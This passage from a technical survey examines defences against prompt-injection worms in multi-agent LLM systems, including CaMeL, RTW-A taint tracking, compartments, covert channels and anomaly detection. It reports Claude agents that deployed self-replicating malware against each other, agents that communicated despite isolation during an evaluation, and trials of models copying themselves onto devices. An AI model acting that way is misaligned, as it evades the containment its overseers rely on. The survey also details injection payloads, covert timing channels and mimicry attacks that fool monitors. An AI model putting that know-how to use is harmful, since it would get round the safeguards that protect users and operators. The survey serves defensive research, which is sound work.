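The loss of usefulness varies much more. In the multi-agent test, it was 40 percentage points for GPT-4.1 but 13 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's figures are harder to interpret because it often refused tasks that contained no attack. It may have associated the benchmark with attacks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues left out the refused tasks, CaMeL lowered Fable 5's success rate from 91 to 84 per cent. Stronger models seem to write better plans, but these runs do not show how much usefulness they would lose with the policies on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that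 switching on the policies halved CaMeL's usefulness on banking tasks. A human reviewer could recover some of the lost usefulness by approving blocked actions, but Hempel and colleagues did not allow this in any of their runs.

Most of CaMeL's failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests came from planning before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected error can add a step, whereas CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. The code that handles each tool's output also has to be written before anyone has seen that output, so the researchers had to add descriptions of the output formats. By its developers' count, CaMeL uses nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

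GPT-5.5's score of zero without any defence is weak evidence that it is safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the attacks were fixed in advance, and that entrants in a large public competition had successfully attacked every leading model tested.

### Data that becomes an instruction at the next agent

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had a quarantined model summarise it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

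The database agent and the coordinator followed their original programs, but the coordinator pasted the summary, with the hidden instruction in it, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted message from its user, and its privileged model wrote a program with an extra line that sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has at least one untrusted data source and lets agents pass the results of one call into the next.

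Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if any of their text depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra separation lowered GPT-5.5's success on harmless tasks from 73 to 66 per cent, and GPT-4.1's from 38 to 25.

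The guarantee covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from a single parent. The team of 20 does not fit this pattern, because its agents also communicate through a shared memory and a common channel. Extending the guarantee to such systems remains an open problem.

### Other ways to control the flow of information

Later designs keep the labels but try to avoid CaMeL's rigid plan. In FIDES (2025), the privileged model chooses one step at a time and stores each result in a variable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that this helps only partly, because some tasks cannot be planned without reading the untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the privileged model has to read the list or abandon the task.

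*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a single ordinary agent that writes code, and the programming language's type system rejects code that would let data flow where it should not. The agent was about as useful as CaMeL. Only one attack succeeded, and it was arguably harmless. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's preferred one, and the benchmark counted the mention as a successful attack.

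Garby and colleagues tried to make these guarantees more reliable. They found that CaMeL's labels can miss information revealed by a branch the program did not take, and that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. They built a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that untrusted inputs can influence trusted outputs only through whether the program finishes or through exceptions the programmer has written in. An agent in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 banking runs and was about as useful as CaMeL with its policies off.

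CaMeLoT instead checks CaMeL's program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take and tests the map against rules such as "never cut a computer off from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and can repair the program before any tool runs. Because the map simplifies loops, the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

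Kairos accepts more risk to be more useful. Its monitor releases an action immediately if the values that determine what it does, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and the data is cleared for its destination. It holds many of the doubtful actions while the agent continues on a provisional copy of its work. A second language model then reviews what the agent did next and decides whether to release or discard the action. With GPT-4.1, 2.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.1 per cent of harmless tasks, slightly more than without a defence. The tests used simulated tools, so they measured the monitor's decisions but did not test the virtual machine.

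The second model has to read untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. When attackers rewrote their injections over six rounds, 8.8 per cent succeeded, although the agent in that test ran on a different model. Rewriting can also help attackers against designs without such a judge. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports raising the attack success rate against Progent from 1.5 to 3.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

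### Why permissions alone did not stop the worm

The designs above mostly protect a single task, but a worm can stay in a file until the next one. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Mingming Zha and XiaoFeng Wang tested whether ordinary permissions could stop such an infection. They took one of the three agent frameworks they had attacked and switched off its permissions one at a time. They call it Framework A rather than naming it because its developers had not yet finished fixing the problem.

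| Permissions | Did the infection persist? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No file writing | No | Yes |
| Minimal | No | No |

When the agent could not send messages, it still saved the payload, so the infection would probably start spreading again if an operator restored messaging. Removing file writing kept the agent from saving the payload but not from passing it on. Only the minimal permissions prevented both saving and spreading, and they also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

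Zha and Wang argue that permissions fail because the worm uses each one as the operator intended. Writing a note, reading it the next day and messaging a colleague are all normal. The danger comes from doing these things in a particular order with content that an attacker influenced, and a permission system that checks each action separately cannot detect the order.

### RTW-A and the forbidden order

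Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, aims to prevent the following sequence for any carrier f, where ≺ means "happens before":

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

W is a tainted write, which saves content to f that came directly or indirectly from an untrusted source. R is an exposed read, which passes the content of f to a model or another component that can act on it. A is a high-risk action, such as sending a message, running a command, changing permissions or writing to a file that agents load automatically. The three events may be days apart and involve different agents.

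A program can still use a tainted file without exposing its contents. For example, a compiler can check the file and return only an error code. Zha and Wang call this an opaque read and allow it because an error code cannot carry an instruction.

RTW-A breaks the sequence at different points, depending on the kind of carrier:

- **Core configuration.** No agent can change the files that define its identity and rules while it is running. An administrator replaces them through a separate, signed update.
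- **Ordinary files.** Agents may write to them freely, but the runtime (the software that runs the agents) keeps a taint label on each file. It refuses an exposed read of a tainted file by any agent that can still take high-risk actions.
- **Long-term memory.** Agents can only propose entries. A proposal enters the memory that agents load automatically if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, applies to a permitted scope, carries little authority and expires on time. "Test server: port 8443" might pass, while "always install this package first" would fail. Short-lived task notes have separate write permissions that expire.
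- **Outside material.** An agent may read a web page or an email, but the runtime then marks the agent as contaminated and withdraws its high-risk powers. It can still summarise, classify and analyse. It regains its powers after a context reset, or when something other than the model clears the content.

Sealing the configuration files works only if the designer finds every file that agents load. Zha and Wang's analysis tool found 11 potential carriers in Framework A and 31 across the three frameworks. Most of them fed into the part of the prompt that usually holds the user's requests, and payloads there were more likely to succeed.

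### The theorem and its assumptions

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the forbidden sequence under RTW-A, however many agents or carriers it passes through. The proof has two cases.

In one case, the payload would have to reach the model from a carrier that received a tainted write earlier. The runtime blocks the read, so the model never sees the payload. Copying the payload through several files does not help the attacker, because anything a contaminated agent writes is tainted too.

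In the other case, a payload arrives from outside for the first time, for example on a web page. The runtime allows the read because there was no earlier write. It then withdraws the agent's high-risk powers, so the agent cannot send the payload on or save it where other agents will automatically load it.

The proof is short, and most of the difficulty lies in what it assumes:

- The runtime sees every exposed read and every high-risk action. A gap like the one in the *AgentWorm* trials, where agents could still write files through an unrestricted tool, would break the guarantee.
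- Taint is never lost. Labels must survive restarts and stay with a file when someone renames it, and everything a contaminated agent produces must carry one.
- The system starts from files that someone has verified as clean.
- Only something outside the model can remove a label. If an agent could declare its own summary safe, a payload could tell it to do so.

Two details of the design weaken the guarantee in practice. In the proof, the runtime refuses every exposed read that follows a tainted write, but in the working design it refuses only if the agent has high-risk powers. An agent without those powers can read the payload, and the withdrawal of powers is then the only protection left. The design also lets a reviewer approve a high-risk action by a contaminated agent, while the proof assumes that the runtime always refuses. A reviewer who approves the wrong message can complete the sequence.

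The theorem also does not cover a backdoor in the shared model, because a backdoored agent can misbehave without reading anything tainted.

### One poisoned web page in the team of 20

Suppose a coding agent in the team searches for an error message and opens a public web page. The page contains hidden instructions to record in the shared memory that every build needs a certain package, and to repeat this advice whenever it hands work to another agent. The package's set-up script steals passwords.

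Without RTW-A, the agent saves the advice as a project note. The other nineteen agents load the note at the start of their next session. If each follows it with probability 0.3, about six of them install the package and start repeating the advice. The release agent may add the package to the software it publishes. Taking down the web page then would not help, because the team has its own copy of the payload.

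With RTW-A, the coding agent can still read the page, but the runtime immediately marks it as contaminated. The agent's note goes into the store of proposed memories, where no agent loads it automatically. The note also fails the format check because it is an instruction about future work. The runtime blocks the agent's message to another agent. When the operator resets the agent, the payload disappears from its context, and none of the other nineteen agents has seen it.

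The bug fix that the coding agent wrote after reading the page is tainted too, even if the code is good. A compiler can check it, but a reviewing agent can read it only after giving up its high-risk powers, which would presumably include approving code. The release agent cannot load it while it has the power to publish. Running the tests also counts as an exposed read, because it passes the file to something that executes it. The fix cannot move forward until someone approves it or an outside check, such as a trial run in a sandbox, clears it.

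### How much honest work the labels would block

Zha and Wang report that RTW-A stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. They tested it only on Framework A, and they do not say how many attacks or ordinary tasks they ran. They are also withholding the detailed policies and the measurements of added delay until the developers have fixed the frameworks. The test is evidence that the mechanism can block these attacks, but it provides little evidence that agents remain useful, because a contaminated agent that can still summarise a document may be unable to do anything with the summary.

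The team of 20 would have this problem from its first bug report. The agent that reads public reports would become contaminated and could no longer message the planning agent or add to the shared memory, which is most of its job. The designer could let it send a form with fixed fields, but that would leave out the reporter's own description, which is often the most useful part of the report. Coding agents that consult public documentation would have the same problem. If people had to approve every message, they would soon be doing much of the team's communication themselves.

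Kairos offers an indirect measurement. When Hempel and colleagues made their monitor refuse every doubtful action instead of holding it for a decision, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 85.1 to 42.7 per cent, while the share of attacks that succeeded barely changed. Kairos's labels are less conservative than RTW-A's because they follow individual values instead of tainting everything an agent produces after reading something untrusted. Hempel and colleagues expect that labelling everything would hold up almost every action after the first untrusted read.

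The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tries to do this for memory. Its system signs every entry and estimates how strongly each earlier entry influenced it. A new entry counts as untrusted only if a chain of strong influences connects it to outside material. Agents can still recall untrusted entries, but cannot use them to justify a sensitive action. In a small banking test with a deliberately vulnerable set-up, attacks succeeded in all six cases without the system and in none with it.

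Taint can be lost when influence is estimated, but RTW-A's theorem assumes this never happens. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose estimates fell with each rewriting, from 0.9 after the first to about 0.22 after the fifth. A threshold of 0.30 would catch a payload after one rewriting but miss it after five. Lowering the threshold far enough would catch the payload after five rewritings, but would also treat more harmless notes as untrusted.

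## Where compartments fail

A compartment limits an infection only if its designers have accounted for every way across its boundary. Zha and Wang state this assumption for RTW-A, whose runtime must observe every risky read and action, but most designers leave it unstated. They list the channels between components, guard each one, and treat whatever lies on either side as separate. Failures usually come from something shared by both sides that the designers didn't list.

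### Channels that nobody listed

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to its author. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could hide data in its bill or switch between heavy and light computation so that an observer can read the data from the machine's speed. Lampson called a route like the machine's speed, which nobody intended to carry information, a covert channel.

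Suppose the operator of the 20-agent team splits it into four compartments of five, each with its own machine, memory store and credentials, but all four share one build queue. An infected agent in one compartment can send bits by lengthening the queue or leaving it short, and an infected agent in another can read them by timing its own builds. At one bit a minute, a 128-bit key would leak in just over two hours, and a 500-character instruction would take almost three days to send.

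A covert channel needs a cooperating component at each end. Messages hidden in a queue's waiting times, for example, could not infect an uncompromised agent, because it does not look for messages there. Covert channels are therefore better suited to stealing secrets or coordinating already infected agents than to infecting new ones. A backdoor in a model that the agents share could provide the cooperating components at both ends from the first day.

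Ordinary channels that someone overlooked, such as file names, error messages and a shared log folder, are worse for spread because they can carry text that an agent will read. The bug-report agent's form becomes another such channel if its version field accepts any text. If every field is instead limited to a fixed list, with 200 component names, 30 version numbers and ten severity scores, there are 60,000 possible forms, and each carries less than 16 bits. Leaking the 128-bit key would then take at least nine forms, and no form could hold an instruction.

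Isolation can also fail during tests designed to contain AI agents. In July 2026, agents OpenAI had meant to isolate during a cyber evaluation communicated and acted together, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) and 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026). Anthropic searched its own records for cyber evaluations with unintended internet access, and its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that also had it.

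An operator can look for forgotten channels by planting a codeword, like the tracer for estimating β, in one compartment and searching the other three for it. The search can miss a channel that no agent has used yet, so the operator should also try to cross the boundary from inside. Blocking every connection by default and opening only the necessary ones is safer, since a forgotten channel then stays closed.

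Covert channels need different treatment because the shared resource has a legitimate use. Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance how the program will appear from outside. For example, returning every build result after exactly ten minutes hides the length of the build queue, provided that no build takes longer, but it delays most results. Lampson expected full masking to require a lot of resources and suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. Giving each compartment its own queue would remove this channel, but four queues need more hardware than one.

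### Intermediaries with access to everything

Some components have to cross boundaries to do their job, which makes them potential confused deputies. The term comes from a 1988 note by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost the records.

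Neither the user nor the compiler violated a permission. The compiler had authority from both its user and the system, and it could not specify which it was using for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both names a file and carries the right to use it. A user who wants output in a certain file must give the compiler the token for that file, so users cannot direct output to files for which they have no token.

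In the team of 20, the most likely deputy is the planning agent, which assigns work to all four compartments and reads their results. An infected coding agent that cannot read another compartment's release notes might ask the planning agent to include them in the next task description. If the runtime checks only the planning agent's permissions, it allows the request because the planning agent can read those notes.

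The runtime could instead limit each request to actions that both the planning agent and the requester are allowed to take. That blocks the theft, but it also interferes with planning. If the rule also covers reading, a plan that draws on notes from all four compartments can be read only by agents with access to all four sets, and the planning agent may be the only one. Someone then has to decide which facts can leave each compartment, and every exception restores some of the planning agent's earlier power.

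Treating each compartment as a single individual shows how much the coordinator matters to an outbreak. Let c be the chance that an infected compartment infects the coordinator before anyone cleans it, and d the chance that an infected coordinator then infects any one of the other compartments. With four compartments, each infected one infects 3cd others on average. If c and d are both 0.5, that is 0.75, and the infection tends to die out. With ten compartments and the same values, the average is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the infection can spread. Using more, smaller compartments reduces the loss from each infection but gives the coordinator more compartments to infect, so it can make an outbreak more likely unless c or d also falls.

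The coordinator needs to read from many compartments or write to many, but it often doesn't need to do both with free text. For example, ordinary software could assign tasks by number and check deadlines without reading anyone's notes. A separate agent could read notes from every compartment and report to a person, but not be allowed to send text back to the compartments. Malicious text could still spread through that person, who may paste a suspicious summary into a new task. Peters-Gill and colleagues' rule of separating instructions from data addresses part of this problem, but it works only for agents arranged in a tree.

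A confused deputy is hard to find in ordinary logs because every action appears under the deputy's name, and the deputy had permission for all of them. An operator who also records which agent first made each request can search for actions that agent could not have taken directly. Most of these will be legitimate, since the deputy's job is to pass on work, but the list is much shorter than the full log.

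### Suppliers that serve every compartment

Malicious code can reach every compartment without crossing between them if they all download it from the same source. Building software requires outside packages, so a firewall that blocks nearly everything else will often still allow connections to a public package registry. If a package in that registry is malicious, every compartment can install it without breaking any rules.

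In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If any allowed publishing to npm, the worm used them to release infected versions of the developer's other packages. On 23 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that more than 500 packages had been compromised. GitHub, which runs npm, removed them and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. That ended the wave, but a new version infected hundreds more packages in November.

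GitHub could stop the September wave centrally because every infected package passed through its registry. But removing a package there does not remove copies developers already installed, and the stolen credentials keep working until someone revokes them.

Model files can carry ordinary programs too. Many older ones use pickle, a Python format that can run instructions as the file loads. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, whose scanner had not flagged them. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs reporting them on 20 January, and changed the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial than a working campaign. A team can avoid this route by accepting only formats that store numbers and no instructions, such as safetensors, though the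 numbers can still encode a backdoor.

Agent add-ons combine the two risks because a "skill" may contain both a program and text that the model treats as instructions. Add-ons were also the most successful attack route in the *AgentWorm* trials. The underlying model also comes from a single supplier, and its weaknesses are present in every compartment.

If agents in four compartments that have exchanged nothing start to contact the same unknown server within an hour, the operator should suspect a supplier attack through something the agents all installed. The operator can then use an inventory of which versions run where to find what to remove. Without an inventory, the team may spend its first hours looking for a message that carried the attack between compartments, even though no such message was sent.

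To reduce the risk, the team can keep its own store of approved packages and install only exact versions whose digital fingerprints match. A matching fingerprint proves that a file has not changed since approval, but not that it was safe then. The team could also wait a week before adopting a new release, in case someone else finds a problem first. But delaying every update also leaves known security flaws open for that week. Urgent fixes need a faster route, and an attacker may try to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix.

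Staggering updates across compartments is a useful compromise. If one compartment of five agents installs a release on Monday and the others install it on Thursday, a payload that is detectable within three days reaches five agents instead of 20, but one that stays dormant until Friday still reaches all 20.

### Different platforms and an adaptable worm

Variety among the machines on a network blocks a worm's spread only if the worm carries a fixed set of attacks. A worm written to exploit one flaw in Windows, for example, fails on a Linux server or a camera, so designers sometimes count variety as a boundary between compartments.

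*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, describes a worm that uses an openly available language model to choose an attack for each machine. The researchers released it into an isolated test network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. It took about five days to reach half the network.

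Only 306 of the worm's 954 attempts (32 per cent) produced a new copy, but other copies could try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 69 per cent of the time. Variety among machines slowed the worm, which had more difficulty with Windows than with Linux, but did not block it the way a closed connection does.

The test network was much easier to attack than a well-run one. The researchers planted at least one flaw on every machine, let every machine reach every other, and installed no antivirus software or active firewall. In the main runs, they also served the language model from a shared pool of hardware. A real worm would have to rely on captured machines, so it might spread more slowly. In separate tests, the worm set up its own copy of the model in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. It did not try to hide, and did not need to, because no defender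 was watching the network. The experiment shows that an adaptable worm can spread across platforms, but gives little idea of how far it would get against active defenders.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the research group GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study a different kind of attack, worms that destroy data on the scale of WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They argue that the main obstacle to such worms is the need for a rare "elite exploit", an attack that spreads without any action by a user, gains extensive control and works on widely used software.

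Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop a worm within three months. In that scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The survey also predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. The median expert had expected AI to provide this level of help in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative.

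An elite exploit could cross four compartments because they all run the same operating system or firewall, but one patch would close the hole in all of them. The worm in the Toronto tests instead looked for whatever weakness each machine had, so a single patch would close only one of its routes.

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months from copying themselves across household devices such as cheap television boxes. A worm that carried its own model would take days rather than minutes to double the number of infected devices, but it could not be shut down from any central point.

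The experiments behind this estimate tested parts of the process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a simulated network, a much larger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that GLM-5.2 was too large for those machines. It ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on each target. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread, so the trials did not demonstrate a worm without a central point of control. Fifteen television boxes ran a mid-sized model together, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes.

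The access was also artificially easy. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the target machines required no login and that the researchers had told the models to spread (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to appear, but expects their main effect to be on the economics of attack and defence (Engadget, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*). Mirai, a network of hijacked devices from 2016, worked on many kinds of hardware, but people had to adapt it to each one. The forecast of a capable small model by the end of 2026 is based on past rates of improvement. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the likelihood of AI spreading autonomously is unknown, but neither zero nor guaranteed (Geo News,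 2026, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*).

Segmentation still helps against all these worms by limiting how many machines they can reach, and patching helps by reducing how many of those they can infect. If the 33 machines in the Toronto test were split into three groups of 11 with no route between them, a worm that started in one group could infect at most 11. It might well infect more than 62 per cent of that group, because it could spend more time on each machine. Guan and colleagues recommend both segmentation and patching, along with checking every access request instead of trusting machines because they are on the internal network.

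Patching has to be fast. With access to the published details, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three test machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. By contrast, WannaCry exploited a flaw that had a patch available for months, but many organisations had not installed it.

The slower pace gives defenders some time. Half of 33 machines in five days is just over three a day, so an operator who noticed the worm on its second day would probably have fewer than ten machines to clean. A worm that carries its own model also has to copy several gigabytes to each new device and trade off speed against stealth, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. For the largest models, experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect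 hundreds of gigabytes of suspicious traffic on a monitored network.

A compartment whose agents exchange only short messages can refuse files large enough to contain a model. That would not stop a small program that queries a model running elsewhere, as the worm in the Toronto tests did on machines too weak to run one. The compartment's rules therefore have to cover outgoing connections as well as the size of incoming files.

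### Counting what the compartments share

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same Claude model deployed self-replicating malware against one another after being given competing goals, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Each copy had its own virtual machine, but all three were rewriting one shared codebase, so the compartments did not separate their work.

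The designer of the 20-agent team can check for this by listing everything that two or more compartments share. If a payload could pass through a shared item, the compartments that use it count as one. The largest resulting group is the most the team can lose to one infection.

| What the four compartments share | Most agents one infection can reach |
|---|---|
| Nothing that can carry a payload | 5 |
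| One writable disk between two compartments | 10 |
| A coordinator in one compartment that sends free text to two others | 15 |
| One memory store that all agents read and write | 20 |
| One package that every compartment installs | 20 |

In the worst case, the shared items in the last two rows cancel the whole benefit of the division, even if the other boundaries are perfect. An infection that never reaches the shared item still stops at five agents, so the average cap depends on how often infections reach it. If a fraction q of infections reaches the memory store, the average cap is 5 + 15q agents. When q is one third, the average cap is ten, the same as for two compartments of ten that share nothing.

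## Detecting foreign code by learning what is normal

When every compartment installs the same package or reads the same memory store, dividing the system no longer limits the damage, and the defender has to recognise the payload. A scanner that searches for known attacks will miss a new one. The defender can instead record how the system normally looks or behaves and treat any departure as suspect. Cohen's theorem means that this cannot work perfectly, and false alarms are at least as big a problem as missed attacks.

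### Negative selection

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned the body's way of discarding receptors that react to self into an algorithm for noticing changes to stored data:

1. Cut the protected data (self) into strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Discard every random string that matches a self string. The survivors are the detectors.
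4. Keep comparing the detectors with the protected data. No detector matched the original data, so a match means that something has changed.

Two strings match if they agree at r or more neighbouring positions. If they had to agree everywhere, each detector could recognise only one string. In an example from the paper, the self strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The random string 1000 fails because its last three digits agree with those of 0000, and 1100 fails because its last two do. The string 1101 matches no self string, so it becomes a detector. If an attacker then changes 0000 to 0101, the detector matches the new string and raises an alarm. It would miss a change to 0010, so a real system needs more than one detector.

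If two random strings match with probability Pm, a set of Nr detectors misses a random new string with probability (1 − Pm)^Nr. The amount of protected data does not appear in this expression, so the same number of detectors can guard a small file or a large one. But the more data there is, the harder it is to find random strings that match none of it. The number of random strings the defender has to generate is

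N = −ln(Pf) / (Pm(1 − Pm)^Ns)

Pf is the acceptable probability of a miss, and Ns is the number of self strings. The number of detectors required is −ln(Pf)/Pm, and the probability that a random string matches none of the self strings is (1 − Pm)^Ns.

If Pm is 0.01 and the defender accepts a 10 per cent chance of a miss, the system needs about 230 detectors. With 100 self strings, 37 per cent of random strings survive, so the defender has to generate about 630. With 1,000 self strings, only one in 23,000 survives, so the defender has to generate about 5.3 million, more than 8,000 times as many.

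### Whether negative selection can scale

Forrest and colleagues saw this growth in their own tests. They needed about 35,000 random strings to produce 46 detectors for 128 self strings of 32 bits, a total of half a kilobyte. Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley later tried negative selection on real network traffic and reported a severe scaling problem. They concluded that it was better suited to removing bad detectors than to producing good ones. Thomas Stibor and colleagues questioned the need for such detectors, since a defender with a record of normal data can compare new data with that record directly.

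A stricter matching rule solves part of the scaling problem. The system has to generate the fewest random strings when Pm, the probability that two random strings match, is about 1/Ns, where Ns is the number of self strings. With 1,000 self strings, lowering Pm from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the number of random strings from 5.3 million to about 6,300, but raises the number of detectors needed from 230 to 2,300.

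Real programs are also easier to protect than random data. In one experiment, Forrest and colleagues protected a DOS program of 655 strings and then infected it with a simple virus. The formula predicts that producing ten detectors for random data would take roughly 100 million random strings. For this program it took about 7,300, presumably because program code is repetitive. The detectors caught the virus in all 100 trials, helped by the 300 bytes of new code it added to the file.

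In 2009 Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor removed the need for exponential computation with matching rules of this kind by computing a compressed description of all the possible detectors instead of generating them one at a time. The scaling criticism therefore applies mainly to generating detectors at random. Stibor's question is harder to answer, but detectors have one advantage over a record of normal data. A defender can divide them among many machines, because each detector can raise a valid alarm by itself. A machine with only part of the normal record cannot tell whether an unfamiliar string is new or belongs to the part it lacks.

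Giving each machine different detectors also makes up for weak detection. In another test, a set of 50 detectors missed a change to a single program instruction 62 per cent of the time. If five machines each had an independent set, all five would miss the change only 9 per cent of the time. Some of the machines would still be infected, but at least one would probably raise an alarm.

Negative selection suits only data that rarely changes. In the team of 20, it could protect the framework's program files but not the shared memory, which changes with every note. A digital fingerprint does the same job for a fixed file with much less computation. Both methods would treat a model that arrived with a backdoor as self. Negative selection also misses deletions, and an attacker could in principle assemble a virus entirely from pieces of self. Forrest and colleagues suggest cutting the data into different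 lengths on different machines, so that few pieces would pass on all of them.

### Recording what a program does

The contents of most of a working system change too often to be checked against a fixed record, but its behaviour may be steadier. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls made by programs that run with full administrative rights, because these programs do the most damage when an attacker takes them over. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

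Their example of a normal trace has eight calls:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

A window four calls wide moves along the trace one call at a time:

```
open,  read,      mmap,      mmap
read,  mmap,      mmap,      open
mmap,  mmap,      open,      getrlimit
mmap,  open,      getrlimit, mmap
open,  getrlimit, mmap,      close
```

For each window, the method records which calls came one, two and three places after the first. Shorter windows at the end of the trace supply the last few pairs. Suppose the program runs again and the fourth call is `open` instead of `mmap`. The new trace contains 18 pairs of calls, four of which are not in the record. For example, `open` had never come directly after another `open`. The mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22 per cent.

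The researchers tested the method mainly on sendmail, a widely used and complicated mail program. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible. These messages produced over 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the record needed only about 1,500 pairs. Other programs were easy to distinguish from sendmail, with mismatch rates of about 5 to 32 per cent. Attacks on sendmail and on the printing program lpr stood out less clearly.

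| Event | Mismatch rate, windows of six calls |
|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail write to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack on sendmail through the system log, four runs | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack that makes lpr overwrite a file | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old sendmail file-decoding feature | 0.3% |
| Two failed break-ins | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Accidental loop in which two accounts forward mail to each other | 1.8% |

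No single threshold separates the attacks from the accidental forwarding loop. A threshold of 0.2 per cent would catch every attack but also flag the loop, while one of 2 per cent would not flag the loop but would miss several attacks. An operator might want to know about a forwarding loop, but an automatic defence should not treat it as a break-in.

These tests are also a poor measure of false alarms, because the researchers kept adding new normal patterns to the record until their normal test messages produced no mismatches. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) also recorded programs in live use. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) reviewed the work ten years later in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* and reported that normal behaviour did settle into a limited set of patterns. For lpr at the Massachusetts Institute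 of Technology, new patterns became rare after an initial period. They also found that many of the anomalies in their experiments came from harmless causes such as failed print jobs and configuration errors.

System-call monitoring could help the team of 20 against malicious programs. If a package's set-up script starts a process that the installer never normally starts, the monitor may detect it. This monitoring is much less useful against malicious text. An agent that saves a poisoned note in the shared memory makes the same system calls as an agent that saves an honest one, because the notes differ only in content. The same would have been true in the *AgentWorm* trials, where infected agents wrote the payload to a file with the framework's own tool. To detect infected agents, a defender also has to monitor their messages and tool use.

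### Attacks disguised as normal behaviour

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied how an attacker who knows how a system-call monitor works can evade it. They examined pH, a later monitor from the same research programme, whose source code was public. In what they call a mimicry attack, an attacker who has taken control of a program separates the harmful system calls with others that have no effect. Every short window of calls may then look normal, even though the whole sequence does damage.

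They used a search program to look for a disguised version of a published attack on a file-transfer server. The original attack could not pass undetected because it needed some calls that the server never normally made. They replaced those steps with others that had a similarly harmful effect, and within a few hours found a sequence that produced no mismatches, so lowering the alarm threshold would not have helped.

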